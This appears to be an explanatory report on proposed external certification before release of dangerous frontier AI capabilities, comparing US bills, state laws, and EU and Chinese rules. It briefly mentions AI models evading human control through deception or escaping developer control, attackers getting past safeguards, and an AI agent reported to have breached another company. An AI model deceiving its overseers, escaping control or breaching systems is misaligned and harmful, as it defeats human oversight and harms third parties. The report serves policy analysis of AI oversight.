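# Required external certification before the release of dangerous AI capabilities

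## What a release gate is and why one is proposed

Required external certification is a proposed rule that would bar an artificial intelligence (AI) developer from releasing a model with a dangerous capability until an outside body certifies it. The developer would still decide how to use the model inside the company and, under some designs, would also choose the first outside users. The restriction on release is called a release gate, which is a rule that forbids release until a stated condition is met. New drugs and new types of aircraft have faced gates of this kind for decades. The idea has had serious backers for AI since 2023, and related requirements have reached the US Congress in bills such as the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI supports that bill's provision for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

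### Terms

The rule targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A dangerous capability is something such a model can do, or help a user do, that could cause mass harm. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give four examples: letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, attacking computer systems with catastrophic results, and evading human control through deception. They concede that the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" is unclear. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still reports little agreement about which risks are key.

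Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. A developer can offer the model as a service, in which case users send requests to the developer's computers and never get a copy of the model. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter a copy. Limited release makes the model available only to selected outside users. Internal use means the developer's own use of the model for research, testing, writing the company's software, and building later models.

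Laws and papers often say "deployment" instead of "release", but the word's meaning varies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses it for releasing a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts a model as deployed when only the company's own staff put it to economically relevant use. A statute that forbids "deployment" without a certificate could therefore cover such internal use or only release outside the company, depending on how it defines the word.

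Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for abuse, and limiting who gets access. Developers combine several in the hope that one catches what another misses, but attacks still get through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A certifier therefore has to judge both what the model can do and how well its safeguards prevent harm.

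Certification itself has a settled meaning outside AI. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organization, describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The formal vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, has a shorter version, "third-party attestation", which IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes. So there has to be a requirement, a decision that the evidence satisfies it, and someone other than the maker to take that decision. Several neighbouring activities lack one of these or attach it to something else:

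- Testing measures. A laboratory can report that a model broke into eight of ten practice networks when nobody has said how many is too many.
- An audit checks a company's practices or claims from outside. For Brundage and colleagues it means verifying what a frontier developer says about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to confidential information. The audit can end in a damning report and the model can still go on sale the next morning.
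- Licensing a company attaches the permission to the firm. A licensed developer might release its fifth model on the strength of its procedures although no outsider has examined the fifth model.
- In self-certification the developer issues the statement about its own product. ISO/IEC 17000 reserves the word "declaration" for this.

Certification becomes a gate only when a law makes release depend on it, because a certificate does not block anything by itself. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, takes its definition from the same ISO standard and notes that such a statement provides no legal guarantee of its own.

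### One model on its way to release

Suppose a company has finished training a "flaw-finding model" that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human help. The company wants to sell access to the model.

The case is barely hypothetical. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. TechSpot's *Anthropic unveils new powerful AI that finds software flaws* quotes the company as saying it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead provided access through a defensive programme, Project Glasswing. *Anthropic and industry leaders debut Project Glasswing to preempt AI-driven cyberattacks* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including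 Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organizations with access. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class open to the general public, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and found that it could complete both of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, but this test was not a certification, and Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model.

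Under the simplest form of the gate, the flaw-finding model would pass through these points between the end of training and its first sale.

| Point | What someone must settle | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | How hard to probe the new model, and for which skills | Developer |
| Coverage | Whether the model falls under the rule | Developer at first, by applying the legal threshold; the outside body may disagree |
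| Internal use | Whether staff may run it on the company's own code or use it to build the next model | Developer |
| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and customer checks to add | Developer |
| Limited release | Whether a few chosen firms, say a bank and a browser maker, get it now | Developer under some designs, outside body under others |
| Application | When to apply, with which version and what evidence | Developer |
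| Examination | Which tests to run and which of the developer's claims to check | Outside body, within the access it has |
| Verdict | Pass, pass with conditions, or refuse | Outside body |
| Sale | Whether to release after all, when, and at what price | Developer, within the conditions |

The outside certifier clearly controls only the examination and the verdict. By the time of the examination, the developer may have been running the model internally for months, and the bank and the browser maker may have been using it too. The developer also chooses which version and what evidence the certifier examines.

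Other designs involve an outside body much earlier. Under the regime proposed in *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a developer that plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computation must first get a training authorization. This covers the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and security measures. During training, which is monitored, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. Once the experiments have been run after training, the regulator checks the results and, if all goes well, a document sets out the conditions of release. Salvador allows that a first version of the regime might drop the approval before training and keep only the one before sale, which would be close to the two-part rule.

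### The case for a gate, and the objections

The case for a release gate starts with harm to third parties. If a criminal buys access to the flaw-finding model and uses it to shut down a hospital's records, the hospital suffers even though it was never a customer and never agreed to the risk. Salvador calls this a market failure because the danger is spread over a large population while the developer and its users collect most of the reward. When harms are traceable and of ordinary size, the threat of lawsuits makes developers account for the risk. Here, however, the hospital would have to show which model found the flaw, and a large enough attack would cost more than any company could pay. Liability and fines also apply only after the damage is done. Anderljung and colleagues draw the same contrast between penalties for non-compliance and a licence, which acts in advance. Liability is still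 useful, but a gate is meant for the worst cases, which liability leaves uncovered.

Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about frontier models rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Under a gate, a developer could not release its product without disclosing this information to the certifier. Requiring publication instead would be cheaper and need no certifier, but Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. For example, a full description of the flaw-finding model's filters would show people how to get round them. They also have some evidence that outside examination helps, since government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which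 the developers fixed before release. Because those testers were not certifying the models, this evidence supports giving experts access more than it supports giving them the power to refuse a release.

The developer may not know either, which is a harder problem for this premise. Anderljung and colleagues point out that particular skills can appear suddenly as models grow, and that users keep finding abilities the developer missed. For example, just asking a language model to reason step by step improved its performance a good deal. A gate can move knowledge from the company to the certifier, but if nobody has that knowledge, someone has to produce it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

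Competition makes both problems worse. A developer that spends three more months on safety work may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Salvador cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. A developer may still hold back voluntarily, as Mythos Preview's did when it kept the model off the general market, which suggests that reputation and fear of causing a disaster also matter. Hatheway replies that relying on such restraint makes safety depend on which chief executive happens to be in charge. One firm's restraint doesn't bind its rivals, and it may even create a market opening for a less careful one. A gate imposes the same delay on every developer within the law's reach but none on those outside it,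 which is why Salvador worries about rules so heavy that the United States loses its lead.

The last premise is that some releases cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall published weights, since anyone can download, change and share them. Even a limited release can lead to weights being shared publicly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

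The company with the flaw-finding model plans to sell it as a service, which it can switch off, so the release would be partly reversible. But withdrawing the model would not recover data that thieves had stolen with it or erase attack code it had written for them. Its answers can also help train imitations. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to tune LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, though later work found that the copy fell short of the original. A gate therefore matters most for open weights, which can't be withdrawn. For services, a regulator with the power to order recalls could provide some of the same protection. Salvador wants this power too, modeled on the 2024 grounding of Boeing's 737-9 MAX.

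Someone could accept all four premises and still oppose a gate because it would delay a model's benefits. The skill that makes the flaw-finding model dangerous also helps repair software. Glasswing's first month turned up more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 in its Firefox browser. Each month a model waits for certification, most defenders go without it. However, these results came from about 50 partners under a limited release, without a general sale. They support giving defenders early access, and they explain why some gate designs let the developer decide whether to do so.

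A refusal only delays a capability's arrival. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the delay would last only months unless the gate also covers those models. How much a delay helps depends on how fast people can patch software. HotHardware reports that some volunteer maintainers have asked Anthropic to send them bugs more slowly because they cannot keep up. Maintainers who are behind need the extra time, but a short delay may end before they have caught up.

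Anderljung and colleagues themselves list further drawbacks. Rules written too early may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, they may also burden safety research, and large incumbents can handle paperwork that would force a newcomer out of the market. They concluded in 2023 that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that requiring it for the models of that time could be excessive.

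### Where the proposal came from

Most of these schemes are modelled on American drug law, and Salvador recounts the disaster that led to it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The agency had only 60 days to refuse. Another drug disaster led Congress in 1962 to extend the limit to 180 days and to require proof that drugs work.

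Lawyers had proposed "an FDA for algorithms" by 2017, but the proposal for frontier models dates from 2023. That spring Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, both told the US Senate that they favoured some form of licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* followed, with 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It laid out three ways to make developers meet safety standards: voluntary self-regulation and certification, an authority that punishes violations, and a government licence to release a model, perhaps with another to develop one. It argued that the voluntary approach would probably not be enough, and that a release licence alone probably would not be either, because thieves can steal a model before release, staff and contractors use it before then, and some models may never go on general sale.

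In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. Their licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The licence was mainly for companies rather than individual models, as the one-page text requires a testing programme but does not require each model to pass. The framework also provides for legal liability, including a right for injured people to sue.

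The proposals of August 2024 moved the decision to the individual model. Salvador borrowed mostly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft after ground and flight tests. He cites two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, but that death count excludes the two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell used the drug regulator as their comparison. Salvador cites them on the difficulty of listing everything a safe product must do when a technology has novel risks, a problem aircraft engineers mostly do not face.

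The value of such a gate depends on whether the certifier can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, given the available tests, its access to the model, the people it can hire and its incentives to look hard. It also depends on whether the harm would result from release. Even a certifier that never made mistakes couldn't prevent harm from the flaw-finding model if someone stole the weights before the company applied for certification, or if the company itself caused the harm by using the model before release.

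## Which laws and bills require approval before release

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States requires a developer to get an outside body's approval before releasing a frontier model. China requires such approval for AI services open to the public, but its review mostly covers what a chatbot will say. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval outright. The American AI Security Act would require a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) but let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. Most other laws and bills let the developer decide whether to release.

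These laws and bills differ in whether outside review is compulsory, whether it must finish before release, whether anyone can block the release, what happens if a deadline passes with the review unfinished, and whether the rule covers internal use. A law that is strict on one of these points is often weak on another. For example, it can require a review that ends months after the first sale, or let an official stop a model that no outsider has had to examine.

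It also matters whether a law requires permission for release or only gives an official a veto. If the developer needs permission, the model stays off the market until the agency approves it, so an understaffed agency will cause delays. Under a veto, the developer can release the model unless someone in government notices the danger and acts in time, so an understaffed agency will let models through. Default approval, which lets the developer release once a deadline has passed, turns a permission requirement into something close to a veto.

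### Federal policy in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the order's main provision, a framework that lets developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under this framework, the company with the flaw-finding model would give government testers access before the bank and the browser maker. The order states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, which gives the order's number as 14409, also reports that it rules out mandatory licensing. A developer may therefore refuse the government access, or grant it and still release the model whenever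 it likes.

The government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without them. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and research. They give experts access to the models, but a company can still sell a model if it dislikes the findings.

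Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can pick its own.

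CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a December 3 White House statement that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same day to review compliance. The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, so a company could sign a contract on December 30 and release a new model on January 2, before the auditor had examined anything, without breaking its commitment.

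The law does not currently require approval before release, because the June order expressly disclaims the power to require it and the accord adds no such power. Some observers nevertheless think that approval before release already exists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, says that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

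The claim is harder to dismiss as a description of practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished its testing framework in August but has not published it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) goes further, describing it as a secret system for evaluating which frontier models can be released. A company that wants federal contracts, or fears a harsher law, might treat an official's objection as a refusal, which would look much like licensing to an outsider. Establishing the claim would require an example of a model that officials kept off the market against the developer's wishes, or a term of the framework that lets them do so. Hashim and colleagues make the claim in passing and cite neither. The public record supports only voluntary testing before release, possibly with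 informal pressure behind it. The difference between that and licensing would matter most if a developer disagreed with the testers and wanted to release quickly.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have created more legal duties than the federal government, but none of them requires approval before a model is released. *United States*, a guide to the emerging requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, gives the dates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and is the only one of the three to require outside review. Because these audits are annual and not tied to releases, a model could be released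 and withdrawn between two of them.

California came closer to requiring approval before release in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, before releasing a covered model. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

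### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the federal bills, and it shows how much outside review a law can require without making release depend on approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The bill counts revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

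| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model before or at deployment |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; hire a third party each year to audit compliance with it |
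| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organization for ongoing assessment |

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the Commerce Department would license to assess AI developers. Its job is broader than that of the annual auditor, who checks whether a company follows its own framework. The IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its handling of detected risks are good enough. It sets its own timetable but must report simultaneously to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least every six months.

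Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model belongs to the top tier. Its IVO files a report on January 10, the model finishes training in February, and sales begin in March. The next regular report is due by July 10. The company has broken no rule, although no outsider has reported on the model. The IVO might report sooner, since it has seven days to file a supplemental report once it determines that a new capability invalidates an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, but neither step suspends sales.

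An unfavourable report doesn't suspend a model's release. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes this opinion. A developer that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access or skips a report faces fines of up to $1 million a day. The section doesn't ban releasing a model after an unfavourable opinion, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action". These might give the opinion more force, depending on how the Under Secretary used that power.

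Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could block a model, by issuing an emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the case within 72 hours. A wide range of models could therefore stay on sale even though an IVO considers their safeguards inadequate, because nobody can call their danger imminent.

The closest thing to a licence in the text is a registration rule. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not what the model can do. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day.

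The bill specifies when a limited release counts as deployment, which many proposals leave unclear. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except where the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer has therefore deployed the flaw-finding model if the bank uses it to find bugs in its own software, even though the public has no access, but not if the bank's engineers are mainly testing the model and reporting back. Many early-access programmes do some of both, so their status would depend heavily on how "primary purpose" is interpreted. The distinction has limited consequences under this bill because deployment triggers only a published report, and the developer can delay publishing the report on a confidential deployment made for security reasons if it sends the report to the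 Under Secretary. In a law that required certification before release, the same exception would determine whether a limited release needed a certificate.

This definition of deployment excludes internal use, which the bill covers separately. The IVO must assess catastrophic risks from a very large developer's own use of its models, and large developers must send the government a summary of such risks every three months or on another agreed schedule. The FRONTIER Act is almost the reverse of the two-part rule, because it requires outside scrutiny of internal use but leaves the release decision to the developer.

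The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no vote since. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that keeps any state law more protective than the federal one. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the revision still had no bill text. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills, with no binding federal safety standards, so it seems to have kept the July version's basic approach to release.

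### Bills that come closer to a gate

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the clearest example of a release gate among the bills now before Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe a full licensing regime with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, in which a model needs approval before release and private independent verification organizations (IVOs) do the checking. If an application went unanswered, the model would stay off the market, unless the bill sets a deadline after which approval is automatic. It is also unclear whether approval would depend on an IVO's finding or whether the IVO would only advise an official who could disagree.

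The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and have since circulated a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, that models would have to meet government safety standards, and that the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. They consider it the strongest of the three bills. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

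Its sponsors describe it more modestly. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy says that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. An emergency power is different from a general power to refuse release. If the final bill requires a model to meet the standards and an official to confirm that it does, developers will need approval before release. If it requires only testing and lets the Secretary intervene, they can release a model unless the Secretary acts. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so this may change.

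Another weakness is that both bills would take effect slowly. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs, and developers already in the top tier would then have until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence to comply.

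Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would examine whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

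The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. How strict the bill is depends on whether the NSA may recommend against release altogether. If the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway. The company with the flaw-finding model might hand it over on March 1 and, at worst, wait until April 30.

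An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy a covered system without meeting the programme's obligations, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Those obligations centre on submitting to evaluation. The bill text on Congress.wiki includes certification and licensing among the things that a later plan, based on the test results, should recommend. A developer might therefore meet its obligations by taking the test, even if its model did badly.

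Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would license AI companies through federal charters, which would need reapproval every ten years, and require approval before release for each high-risk system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the Act as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill.

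### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. As in the FRONTIER Act, the review is mandatory, but a company can release a model without waiting for it.

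However, the draft makes it harder to block a model. The government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. Requiring a judge's order protects developers from arbitrary or political decisions, which are a real concern when one official can stop a product worth billions. But it also means the government must prove its case to stop a model, whereas a law requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on the developer.

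Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The bar on other agencies gives this argument some support, but how much is uncertain because it depends on which existing powers a court would have let those agencies use against a model.

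Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30, when he published an outline for legislation. It includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also mentions a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successors. The outline is a blog post, so it leaves open whether a model would need approval after testing.

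### The thresholds that trigger review

Lawmakers mostly choose which models to examine by the amount of computation used in training, because developers can estimate that in advance and nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and later fine-tuning. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development instead of reviewing each release, starts at 10²⁵ operations, and its proposed Department of AI would adjust the figure every year.

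Computation is a rough guide to danger. If better methods let a company build the flaw-finding model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds, which makes sense when ordinary models exceed them and overload the system with harmless cases, but not lower them. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

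The revenue and spending thresholds are meant to exempt small companies, but they can also exempt well-funded developers of highly capable models. The IVO requirement applies only to companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending over three years. A young laboratory with $12 billion of investors' money to spend but only $1 billion in revenue would be exempt, however capable its model. Anthropic's framework, on which its draft is based, would cover that laboratory because it applies to developers of very large models that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

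The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have already changed these criteria once. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that a June predecessor of the bill applied a $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, whereas the state laws applied a revenue test only to large ones. The July text follows the states on this and also adopts their condition, absent from the June draft, that the deaths or damage in a "catastrophic risk" come from a single incident. Under this narrower definition, a model that helped a thousand criminals do $2 million of damage each would not qualify unless their crimes counted as one incident.

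Thresholds can also exclude unreleased models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on shutting down AI systems, covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had breached another company, and that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

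### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to start selling the model. The Act does require certification by an outside body before sale for certain other products, such as some biometric systems.

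Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This veto normally applies after release, and it has little effect once a model's weights have been published.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show compliance with the Act. The Code adds a requirement that signatories use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, normally by the time the model goes on the market, but sales can begin without the Office's agreement. The Act largely excludes models used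 only for a company's internal processes, but if a model will be put on the market, the Code requires risk assessment during development too.

China's system is the closest to a working version of the two-part rule. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats registration as a condition for opening such a service to the public, although the wording suggests only a paperwork requirement and the older algorithm rules allow filing shortly after launch. The Measures have no default approval, so a service cannot open while its application is unanswered. They do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to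 the public in China, so decisions about internal use are left to the developer.

However, the review is aimed at different harms. A 2024 technical standard from a Chinese standards committee lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialized services. The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and in a sample of 1,000 or more, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

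Clear numerical criteria make such a test easy to run and a rejection easy to justify. But they only measure how a chatbot answers, so the flaw-finding model could meet them and still be able to break into a hospital's network. China's experience is good evidence that a state can require AI services to register before public release, but it is weak evidence that reviewers can recognize a model capable of mass harm.

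### Status and comparison

None of the American bills has become law, and any not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) accordingly calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Some Republicans are interested in a power to block unsafe models, though. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,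 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws.

In the table, "unclear" marks points that the sponsors' announcements, MeriTalk, ObjectSecurity, and Hashim and colleagues leave open.

| Instrument and status | Outside review compulsory? | Must it finish before release? | Can anyone block? | If the deadline passes | Internal use covered? |
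|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order and CAISI agreements (in effect, voluntary) | No | No | Not under the published terms | Developer may release | No duty |
| White House Accord (signed September 2026, voluntary) | No, but signatories promised it | No | No | No deadline tied to release | Partly: monitoring begins in training |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (House committee) | Yes, for large and very large developers | No | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | No deadline tied to release | Yes |
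| FRONTIER Act, November revision (summary published) | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, the government | Unclear | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act (introduced December 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, by government evaluators | Testing comes first; need for approval unclear | Commerce Secretary | Unclear | Yes |
| American AI Security Act (House committees) | Yes, by the NSA | Yes, within 30 or 60 days | In effect the NSA, through its recommendations | Developer may release | Unclear |
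| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (not enacted) | Yes, by the Energy Department | Yes | Only for failing to meet the programme's obligations | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Yes, periodically | No | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | No deadline tied to release | Yes: a judge could halt use |
| California, New York and Illinois laws (in force or enacted) | Only in Illinois, from 2028 | No | No | No deadline tied to release | Partly: California requires risk reports |
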